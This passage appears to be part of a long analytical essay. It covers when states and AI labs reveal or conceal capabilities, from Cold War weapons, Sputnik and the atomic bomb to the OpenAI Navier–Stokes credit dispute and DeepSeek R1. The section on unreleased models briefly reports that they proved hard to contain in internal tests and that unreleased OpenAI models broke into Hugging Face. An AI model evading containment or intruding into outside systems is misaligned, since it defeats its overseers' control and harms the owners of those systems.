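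The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, warned that even a rumour can now trigger "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" before the original researchers have finished. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions. Willison pointed to a parallel in computer security, where word that a program has an unfixed bug may be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. In both fields, a hint is now more useful to a rival because searching takes so little human labour.

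#### Who deserves the credit

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about what happened in the talks and about whether the pair's work influenced the proof. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. He also says OpenAI made two offers, both of which he turned down. Under the first, the pair would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. When he said he would go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

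In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, and only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. His first message to Alpöge offered the pair "all the academic accolades". He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, and said he was reacting to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. No independent source has established which account of the calls is right.

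The dispute over influence began with the method. Buckmaster said he was suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a smooth force, because he knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the problem that way. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, but its Euler proof does not.

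The similarity has an innocent explanation. Two of the four official versions of the prize problem allow a smooth force, and OpenAI says it gave agents all four. The agents could also consult a stored copy of the internet, which may well have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August but not the earlier months of the project. Buckmaster, who says he is not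 accusing anyone, has called for an independent investigation. OpenAI's records of what its agents read and wrote would be the best evidence.

### Models that rivals cannot see

The Navier–Stokes proof came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, and by the end of 2026 much of what rivals had to guess about concerned such models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The models were difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

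Rivals can be fairly sure that the stronger models exist because some of their results are public. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after using an unreleased version of Claude. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Results like these show only the minimum that the models can do.

The sources' statements are weaker evidence of how large the gap is, since "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Employees who want a slowdown also have a reason to stress the danger, and colleagues who hear the same internal discussions are not two dozen independent witnesses. In their replies, the companies did not dispute that stronger models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Outsiders cannot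 tell whether the story was a tolerated leak, because they do not know whether either company could have prevented it.

A decision not to release a model is also hard to interpret. When Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August, it said it had no plans to release the model. Mowshowitz listed several possible reasons: the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to accelerate competitors. Anthropic gave a more ordinary reason in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), saying it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release. Rivals who assumed every withheld model was a breakthrough would therefore overestimate Anthropic.

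Published scores left it unclear how strong Model 2 was. It was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capabilities, which Mowshowitz equated with about a month of progress, though he thought this was probably an underestimate. Its much larger lead on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, together with the company's description, suggested to him that it was several releases ahead for internal purposes. Anthropic also said that it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements.

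The two companies can interpret Mills's report better than anyone else, because each knows how far its own internal models are ahead of its public ones and can guess that the other's gap is similar. Without that knowledge, a Chinese lab or a government learns from the report that the public models understate both companies' capabilities and that the deployment lag is long enough to matter, but not which company is ahead.

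Regular disclosure would make silence easier to interpret. Flerov could draw a conclusion from the missing papers because physicists had published steadily until then. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports, and the August edition described its internal models. If the next one left them out, rivals would have good reason to ask why.

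## When states show a secret weapon and when they hide it

AI labs usually stay silent so that rivals won't hurry or copy them. A government can have a stronger reason to hide a weapon, because some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them, but it can't deter an enemy with a weapon the enemy doesn't know about.

### Weapons that depend on secrecy

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. A rogue American general orders an attack before the Soviets have announced the machine, and Dr. Strangelove complains that keeping it secret defeated its whole purpose. This is the extreme case, because the machine would have worked just as well if every government had known about it, so secrecy gained the Soviets nothing. The real Soviet Union later fielded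 its own version, Perimetr, and kept quiet about it for some time, as Mahnken (2020) points out in *Selective Disclosure*.

Most real cases are harder because secrecy has some benefit. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts a new tank, which still works after the enemy learns about it, with a cyberattack that disables missiles through a flaw in their software, which becomes useless if the enemy repairs the flaw. The paper calls weapons of the second kind clandestine capabilities. *Clandestine Capabilities and Deterrence in World Politics* (Long, 2016) lists certain forms of cyber operations, signals intelligence (intercepting communications), space systems, electronic warfare and stealth as examples.

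The argument starts with the danger of hiding weapons. If each side has weapons that the other knows nothing about, both will be too optimistic about how a war would go, and deterrence is more likely to fail. Announcing a weapon without proof does little good because a state without the weapon could make the same claim. In *Dr. Strangelove*, an American general dismisses the Doomsday Machine as "an obvious commie trick". A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might show the enemy which weaknesses to repair.

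*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states have more reason to reveal secret weapons in a long peacetime rivalry than most scholars had concluded. Long explained why in a 2021 interview with *International Security*. In a major war, a state will just use the weapon. In a crisis, showing it may make the enemy back down, but unless the enemy gives up something for good, it can fix the weakness the weapon exploits and reopen the dispute two years later. In peacetime, a state has a better chance of turning the enemy's caution into lasting gains, for example by influencing which forces the enemy builds.

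Whether to show a particular weapon depends mainly on whether the state could do the same job another way and how long the enemy would take to repair the weakness the weapon exploits. The journal's summary of the article describes the first condition as whether the capability can be "duplicated", meaning that its owner has or could build a substitute, not that the enemy could copy it.

In a hypothetical example, a state expects a rivalry to last ten years, and a secret weapon is worth 1 a year to it as insurance against war, or 10 in all. If the state shows the weapon, the enemy makes a permanent concession worth 4 and starts work on a countermeasure. The weapon keeps its insurance value until the countermeasure is ready, so showing it is worth 5 in total if that takes one year and 12 if it takes eight. The state does better by showing the weapon only if the countermeasure takes more than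 six years.

Suppose the state has a second weapon that does most of the same job, so that without the first it would lose only 0.3 a year. The enemy's concession is worth 0.4 a year. Over the ten years the state would gain 4 and lose at most 3, so it should show the weapon even if the enemy could counter it overnight. In a crisis, the enemy may be able to withdraw its concession as soon as it has a countermeasure. The break-even point for the irreplaceable weapon then rises from six years to just over seven.

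### The Cold War cases

Green and Long illustrate the two extremes with cases from the early 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, a US electronic warfare programme called Canopy Wing could interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Americans kept it secret because it offered a large advantage in a war and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. This disclosure risked less because the Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would have had to change procedures and encryption across a powerful organisation that disliked change.

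Both decisions fit the theory, but they are a weak test of it. Green and Long infer the reasons for each decision from the circumstances, and the account of Canopy Wing comes from a hostile intelligence service.

Their main case is more useful because American policy changed over time. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Tracking them gave a warning of Soviet preparations for war that was hard to get any other way, and officials thought the Soviets could easily make the submarines harder to find. The United States therefore guarded the secret closely until a spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy gave it to the Soviets.

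The Soviet Union then built missiles with a much longer range and kept their submarines close to home, where other Soviet forces could protect them. Green and Long treat this as proof that the Americans had been right to fear a countermeasure. The United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost. But Long also described the Soviet response as hugely expensive and slow, so the weakness was harder to repair than American officials had expected. Governments have to estimate how quickly an enemy could respond before they have seen it try.

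In the 1980s American officials talked much more openly about tracking submarines, including in testimony to Congress. They believed that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines however much they learned. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that "the mountain" of American military and industrial power was too high to climb. Long considers the policy fairly effective, but the interview is evidence of what the Americans intended, not of how the Soviets reacted.

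Two other studies complicate this account. Cote's study of Cold War anti-submarine warfare dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s, when American officials were supposedly confident that the Soviets could not build them. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) reviewed American officials' statements about Soviet missile submarines since 1970 and suggested that they may have encouraged the Soviets to expect attacks on those submarines. If so, the Soviets already believed much of what the reveals of the 1980s were meant to show them.

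### When rivals can copy

Green and Long's two conditions leave out the chance that the enemy will copy the weapon. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated this risk in *Correspondence*, where it was called technological diffusion. Suppose that in the invented example, showing the weapon also helps the enemy build one, which is a loss of 3 for the first state. The countermeasure would then have to take at least nine years, instead of six, for the reveal to be worthwhile. Other countries may also learn from the reveal, including some the state did not mean to impress.

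Copying can make a weapon less useful to its first owner even without a countermeasure. Herzog (2025) describes an arms race between technologies that help countries acquire nuclear weapons and technologies that help others detect them. A government that proved it had found a hidden nuclear plant might teach the next builder how to hide one and other governments how to search.

One answer to the diffusion objection is that a state can show what a weapon does without showing how it works. James Holmes, a professor at the US Naval War College, made this point about Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145* (2020). He suggested that a navy could reveal just enough about an anti-ship missile to convince others that it can hit ships at a certain range, while keeping the technical data secret.

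The United States seems to have tried this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar. According to Green and Long, American officials let the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false details about how it worked. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found no evidence that the Soviets had a system for detecting stealth aircraft. This is weak evidence that the deception worked, because the Soviets might have had no countermeasure by then even with accurate information. Mahnken describes a 1985 intelligence estimate that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least ten years because Soviet sensors were limited and Soviet research was slow.

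Holmes also argued against extreme secrecy on military grounds, because a force that never practises with a weapon may use it badly. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that the French army developed in the 1860s in such secrecy that it had few chances to work out how to use it. The gun made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

### Reveals that make the enemy spend

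Green and Long treat an enemy's countermeasure as a drawback of revealing a weapon. Mahnken, who led the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence think tank, thinks provoking one can be the purpose. A state may gain by showing a weapon that is very expensive to counter, even one it never intends to build. His criteria for choosing what to show are how much the enemy cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how fast it can respond, how much effort the response will take, and how quickly the revealing state can make its next move.

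Mahnken's examples come from American competition with the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s. The Soviets spent heavily to defend their airspace, and American strategists hoped that new bombers would make them spend more. The evidence that this worked is not strong enough to support the argument.

The B-1 bomber was a public programme from the start. It was designed to fly low enough to give Soviet radar operators little time to react. In 1987 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said that America's ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had already made the Soviets spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on air defence. Weinberger was reporting to Congress, which decided the Pentagon's budget, so he had a reason to make bombers look like a good investment. The Soviets had also been spending heavily on air defence since 1945, so the total does not show how much the B-1 added.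 Mahnken says that the B-1 influenced the design of a Soviet bomber, the Tu-160, but his source is a website for military enthusiasts.

The F-117, a stealth attack aircraft, stayed secret for much longer. It entered service in October 1983, and the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988. Mahnken, citing a single history of the stealth programme, writes that the Soviets raised their air defence budget by 8% a year after the aircraft was deployed. Even if the figure is right, the cause is uncertain. An increase that began before the unveiling cannot have been a response to it, and between 1983 and 1988 the Soviets could have been responding to press reports about stealth, to the B-1, or to new American cruise missiles.

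American politics also influenced the timing. Defence secretary Harold Brown had announced the existence of stealth technology in August 1980, partly to answer criticism of President Carter for cancelling the B-1. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter's of playing politics with the secret, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the aircraft. The programme's growing budget would also have been hard to hide after 1980. These facts make the reveals look less like a plan to influence the Soviets, though they may still have affected Moscow.

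Security measures added perhaps 10–15% to the price of the B-2, a larger stealth bomber, but the record does not include what its reveal cost the Soviets. The Air Force first displayed the aircraft on 22 November 1988, three years before the Soviet Union collapsed, and Mahnken describes no Soviet response specific to it. Even so, his War on the Rocks article lists the B-2 and F-117 reveals among the cases in which the United States had used this approach successfully.

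The Homing Overlay Experiment was closer to a deliberate trick. In four missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984, the US Army tried to hit a missile's warhead with an interceptor. The directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had scored a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to be worth trying. For the fourth test they left out the explosives but illuminated the target so the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily, and the interceptor hit it.

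A report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, and a 1993 New York Times story are good evidence that officials planned a deception, but the evidence that it changed Soviet behaviour is much weaker. Mahnken quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that Soviet leaders "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat." Dobrynin was describing their reaction to Reagan's announced plans for missile defence, not to the test, and the quote does not show that Moscow spent more because of either. The Pentagon dropped the deception partly because the early misses made it hard to present the system as reliable, and because getting caught would have damaged belief in American technological superiority.

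In Mahnken's best example of wasted Soviet money, the United States may not have intended the waste. The Soviets started two very expensive programmes, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, in response to American plans for fast, high-flying aircraft, most of which never entered service. American bombers flew low instead, where the new Soviet weapons were of little use. Mahnken warns that the approach is unlikely to work as well against China, whose economy is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was.

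### Reveals during a crisis

Green and Long doubt that showing a secret weapon in a crisis achieves much. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 report by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, is more optimistic. It uses a formal model of a long rivalry between an aggressor and a defender. Neither knows the other's true strength, and each treats the other's gain as its own loss. In the model, a state has three reasons to reveal a weapon during a confrontation.

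A state may use a reveal as a substitute for a show of force. This works when the state is much stronger than its rival realises, and only if the rival notices the reveal and understands it. A state may also reveal a weapon to reduce risk when the two sides are about equally strong and the rival is gambling. Jensen and colleagues describe a leader who feels that things are going badly and so takes more chances than a secure leader would. The reveal is supposed to correct the rival's view of the odds and give both sides time to negotiate. Finally, a state may reveal a weapon to compensate for failures that have made it look weak. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to do this because its army has performed poorly in Ukraine.

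These findings follow from the model's assumptions, and the main examples, crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, are hypothetical. The disagreement with Green and Long is smaller than it looks, because in both accounts a reveal can buy time in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues value this more because diplomats might use the time to reach a settlement.

The advice about reducing risk could backfire, though. The report notes that a state may go to war because it expects its chances to be worse later. If the new weapon works but is not yet available in large numbers, revealing it could give a leader who is already gambling a reason to attack before more are built. The report does recognise that reveals can trigger escalation, and it recommends detailed intelligence about how the rival's leaders think.

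### Applying the conditions to AI

An AI developer deciding whether to reveal a capability would consider whether it has a substitute, whether rivals can counter the capability, and how fast they can copy it. The answers differ for a general-purpose model, a cyber capability and a training method.

A general-purpose model is more like a tank than a clandestine capability. It works as well after the reveal as before because it does not depend on a weakness that a rival can repair. The risk is that rivals will copy it. They learn what is possible and, if they can use the model, they can study its answers and try to train their own models to match them. It is hard to tell from announcement dates how much this speeds them up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 approached the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic disclosed that model, but OpenAI must have done most of the work on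 GPT-5.5 before the disclosure.

A developer can protect itself by having a better model in reserve. This is the AI version of Mahnken's question about how quickly a state can make its next move and of Green and Long's question about substitutes. A lab loses little by showing its current model if the next one is nearly ready, but more if it has put all its resources into the current one.

In cyber operations, whether a developer should show or hide a capability depends on whether it is knowledge of a flaw or skill at finding flaws. Knowledge of one software flaw is the purest example of a clandestine capability, because once it is revealed, the software's owner can sometimes fix the flaw by changing a few lines of code. According to Long in International Security, cyber weaknesses can be much quicker to repair than physical ones, although people still have to install the repairs. A model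 that is good at finding flaws remains useful after its developer demonstrates it, because the owner will fix the demonstrated flaw but the model can look for another.

Each repaired flaw is a loss for a government that wants to spy or sabotage, but a success for a developer that wants safer software. The developer can improve its odds by giving defenders the model before attackers have anything similar. The reveal can also take a weapon from an intelligence agency that had no say in the decision, if the model finds a flaw the agency has been secretly exploiting and the software's owner fixes it.

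Copying matters more for cyber skills than Green and Long's conditions suggest. Defenders can fix the flaws that the first model finds, but a rival's copy may find others, and the rival may not share the first developer's restraint. Revealing the capability is therefore safest when repairs are fast and copying is slow. If hospitals or power stations rarely update their software, an attacker with a copied model may exploit flaws before they are fixed.

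Rivals cannot counter a training method that makes models more capable for the same money, because it works no matter who knows about it. But its inventor keeps a lead only while others do not know it, and a rival that already has the computers and staff may be able to copy it cheaply from a few pages of description. Unlike a weapon, the method never has to appear on a battlefield, where an enemy could study it. Outsiders see only the models it produces, so a lab has less to gain from revealing its method than a state has from revealing a weapon, and much more to lose.

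A lab can still publish a method's results without explaining the method, as Anthropic did when Kaplan published its pretraining loss curve. Rivals then know that someone has probably found a way forward, which is roughly what Flerov knew from the missing fission papers. They don't get the kind of detail that Kurchatov later got from the stolen documents. Withholding the details gives less protection than it did in 1942, because AI agents can now do much of the search for the method.

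## Surprise and bluff: the atomic bomb, Sputnik and DeepSeek

Spies had given Soviet scientists much of the design of the American atomic bomb before President Harry Truman first hinted at it to Moscow, then an ally, in July 1945, so his hint revealed less than he thought. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model, and many investors read more into its training cost than the company had claimed. In each case the reaction depended heavily on what the audience already believed.

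### The atomic bomb

On 24 July 1945, during a break in the Potsdam Conference, Truman walked over to Joseph Stalin and mentioned that the United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon. He left his interpreter behind to make the remark seem casual, and he apparently did not say that the weapon was atomic.

American scientists had exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico eight days earlier. Gordin explains in *How Much Did Stalin Know?* that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had already advised Truman to consider telling Stalin something, because using the bomb without a word might damage trust among the allies. Truman and Winston Churchill resisted until they heard that the test had succeeded. Churchill was then inclined to use the news as an argument in the negotiations. Truman's remark was probably too vague to reassure Stalin, as frankness might have, or to frighten him,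 as an open threat might have.

According to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*, Stalin had learned of the atomic bomb project three years before Truman did. At the Potsdam conference, though, Truman thought Stalin had not understood him. He wrote on a photograph from the conference, "He didn't realize what I was talking about!" (Truman Library, 1945).

Stalin also knew about the test. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July and expected a yield of 5,000 tons of TNT. Stalin probably saw this information just before he left for Potsdam. Klaus Fuchs had also given the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb, which they later used as the model for their first.

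Even so, the Soviet project was still small. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, the project's leaders asked for only about 400 more people for Igor Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed about 1,000 people, or perhaps fewer.

#### What Hiroshima added

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. On 20 August Stalin signed the decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put a special committee in charge of building a Soviet bomb. Under the decree, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security services, chaired the special committee and also had to collect more foreign intelligence on atomic bombs. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

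The spies had supplied far more technical detail than anyone could learn from a ruined city. But Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked and that the Americans would use it. The explosion was also about three times as powerful as the 5,000 tons in the agents' report on the planned test. Nobody could have faked the bombing, which mattered to Beria, who had once suspected that his agents' reports were a trap.

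Hiroshima explains the jump in August better than the end of the war does, though both may have played a part. The Soviet Union could not afford a huge atomic programme while it was fighting Germany, but it did not start a crash programme when peace came to Europe in May, the month Beria and Kurchatov made their modest request.

In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says Stalin saw the bombing as aimed partly at the Soviet Union, to deny it gains in the Far East and make it easier to pressure in Europe. Stalin responded by becoming harder to deal with, because he thought any concession would lead to more demands.

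Stalin also concealed his scientists' work on a bomb. Two days after Hiroshima, he told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, that they had tried to make one and had not succeeded, according to the record in the Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*. This was true, but he left out that they were still trying.

#### The Smyth Report

Within days of the Nagasaki bombing, the American army published the Smyth Report, a book by the physicist Henry Smyth about how the bomb had been made. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, scientists wanted citizens to have the facts, while the army wanted to limit what people could say in public. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, let the report describe which methods of producing bomb material had worked because he thought newspapers would soon reveal that anyway, but he held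 back the technical details. Critics objected even then that the broad picture was more useful than the details, which anyone pursuing the right methods would work out.

The Soviets quickly translated the report and read it closely. The first edition had a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors from working. The editors removed it from a later edition. The Russian translation mainly followed the later edition but included the deleted sentence, so somebody in Moscow had compared the two. The removal may have drawn attention to the problem the Americans wanted to hide.

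The Smyth Report may have helped the Soviets in a way that stolen documents could not, because anyone on the project could read and discuss it. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, and some of them credited him with remarkable intuition. The possible benefit is an inference from how the project worked, since the surviving accounts do not measure how much time the report saved.

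#### What historians dispute

Nobody made an official record of the Potsdam remark, according to the State Department's published conference documents. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would make good use of the weapon against Japan. The British foreign secretary remembered only a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter only a nod.

Gordin thinks Truman's remark probably made Stalin speed up the Soviet bomb project, citing Marshal Georgy Zhukov's recollection that Stalin talked that evening of getting Kurchatov to work faster. Two other Soviet officials at the conference wrote similar accounts. But all three accounts were memoirs, and one of the officials, Vyacheslav Molotov, also remembered standing beside Truman during the conversation, where nobody else saw him. A Russian professor who had been at Potsdam told a similar story, but a reviewer in the New York Review of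 Books gave it little weight because the professor's book contained many serious errors. The documents show a large change in the project only after Hiroshima.

Historians also disagree about how much Hiroshima surprised Stalin. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, thinks it was less of a shock than people suppose, given what Stalin already knew. Holloway calls it a shock and notes that Stalin then brought forward his attack on Japan by 48 hours because he feared the war would end without him. The answer depends partly on whether Soviet spies had reported the plan to use the bomb. According to a Carnegie Corporation (1995) summary of Holloway's book, Fuchs had reported it, but in 2018 Holloway said he had seen no document showing that the Soviets knew of the plan.

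Radchenko argues that if Truman meant to frighten Stalin, he failed. Stalin did call off a landing on the Japanese island of Hokkaido two days before it was due to begin, after Truman refused to agree to it. But Radchenko argues that he did so because he still hoped for American cooperation and did not want to endanger the gains the Allies had already promised him. Truman probably misread the retreat as Stalin giving way under pressure.

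Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman said at Potsdam, but that telling him openly about the weapon and proposing to discuss it after the war might have left less bitterness. Instead, the two governments held no substantive discussion of the bomb between Hiroshima and the United Nations negotiations of June 1946.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

American fears of Soviet weapons in the 1950s began with aircraft. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Western observers counted more new heavy bombers than the Soviets had, apparently because the pilots circled round and flew past again. American analysts then forecast about 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63*, a classified assessment from October 1963, put the number at 180 to 205, including refuelling tankers.

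The next reveal was of a real capability. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Both superpowers had already said they would launch satellites as part of an international scientific programme, so the timing of Sputnik doesn't need a military explanation.

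The American government was less surprised than the public. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, that a U-2 spy plane photographed the launch site three weeks before the missile announcement. President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his worries "one iota", according to American Heritage, while the Democratic senator Stuart Symington demanded a special session of Congress. Eisenhower could not fully explain why he was not more worried without revealing the secret flights, and even those had not shown how many missiles the Soviets were deploying.

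#### The boasts and the estimates

In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, but its first ICBM, the SS-6, was a poor weapon. Its fuel could not stay in the rocket for long, and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned military history site, Khrushchev later admitted that the SS-6 had been only a "symbolic counterthreat".

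The test and Sputnik were real, and people who had seen a Soviet rocket put a satellite into orbit could easily believe the boasts that the Soviets were mass-producing such rockets. On their own, the boasts should have had little effect, because a rival can make them whether or not they are true. In June 1959 a CIA paper accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

Many Americans also had a reason to believe it. According to the CIA collection, the highest estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to gain the most funding if the Soviet missile force was large. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funding, gave much lower figures. Opponents of Eisenhower used leaked intelligence to attack him, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

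| Source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | about 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | about 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | at least 120 | 550 |
| Main joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| Army and Navy, June 1961 | "a few" | 100–200 |
| Later counts of launch sites | no more than 25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

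The last row is also an American estimate, but it is based on much better evidence. The Soviets deployed the SS-6 at only four launchers outside the test range. The Army and Navy estimates came closest, but rivalry with the Air Force gave both services a reason to estimate low, so their accuracy may have been partly luck.

In response to the tests and Sputnik, the US government started or sped up about a dozen long-range weapons programmes at once and funded new science courses and student aid. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and, according to Bird and Bird, may have been ahead from that year. *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (RealClearHistory, 2021) argues that the scare helped set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War.

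#### Exposing the bluff

American analysts could show that a missile site existed by photographing it, but to show that the Soviets had few missiles, they had to search almost everywhere one might be. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax, but analysts were unsure how far to trust him. More satellite pictures that summer settled the matter, and in September a panel of experts concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads.

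Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that he and his colleagues had realised by February or March 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States. He may have remembered the discovery as earlier than it was, since the official estimate in June still allowed for 50 to 100 Soviet missiles. However, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told reporters early in the year that there was no gap, which embarrassed the White House.

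On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. Time magazine printed long extracts from the speech. Real Time 1960s, a website that retells the decade's news, quotes his remark that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts. Like the navy in Holmes's anti-ship missile example, he revealed a conclusion but kept the method secret by not mentioning satellites.

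In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric gave two reasons for the speech. The Soviets were pressing the West over access to Berlin, and the Kennedy administration wanted to show that it would not back down. It also wanted its European allies to build up their conventional forces. Kennedy read the text in advance, and Gilpatric found that the speech made his talks with European defence ministers easier.

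The Soviet response is harder to trace. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, answered publicly two days later. On 30 October the Soviets exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, but Khrushchev had announced that test four days before Gilpatric spoke, so it may not have been a reply.

#### The missiles in Cuba

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. One explanation is that Gilpatric's speech had shown him that the Americans knew how few long-range missiles he had. He could no longer rely on the bluff, so he had more need of real missiles within range of the United States.

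This explanation fits the forces he had. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had about 675 launch positions for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the American mainland. It had far fewer ICBMs, and their deployment had stalled in the summer and autumn of 1962, mainly for technical reasons. Shipping shorter-range missiles to Cuba was a quick way to make up the shortage. Weapons and Warfare describes the move as an attempt to even the odds and traces it to a Soviet Defence Council meeting in February 1962, about four months after the speech.

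Other evidence suggests that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba. The National Security Archive describes declassified files on covert American operations against the island after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. These files support the Soviet and Cuban claim that the missiles were there mainly to prevent another invasion. Khrushchev could also have wanted to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. That shortage would have worried him even without Gilpatric's speech, so the speech may have influenced only how urgent it seemed. Neither the dates nor the shortage is enough to settle the question.

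The speech still shows that one reveal can have opposite effects on two sides. It reassured Americans and their allies about the balance of forces, and it showed the Soviets that they could no longer rely on exaggeration. Better information did not end the American build-up, however. In the same speech, Gilpatric listed faster deliveries of missile submarines and greater capacity to build the Minuteman, a new ICBM. The administration knew by then that it was ahead, but it still recommended 1,000 Minutemen, while the Air Force wanted at least 2,000.

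### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models. OpenAI had kept o1's method and weights secret, but DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

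Donald Trump returned to the presidency on the day DeepSeek released R1, and the next day he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek chose the date to embarrass Washington, and competition within China is enough to explain it. DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November and V3, the model underneath R1, in December. The Lunar New Year holiday was nine days away, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a reasoning model on the same day as R1. Stargate could not have been a response to R1, because its backers had planned it for months and construction had already begun at its first site in Texas.

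#### The price of a training run

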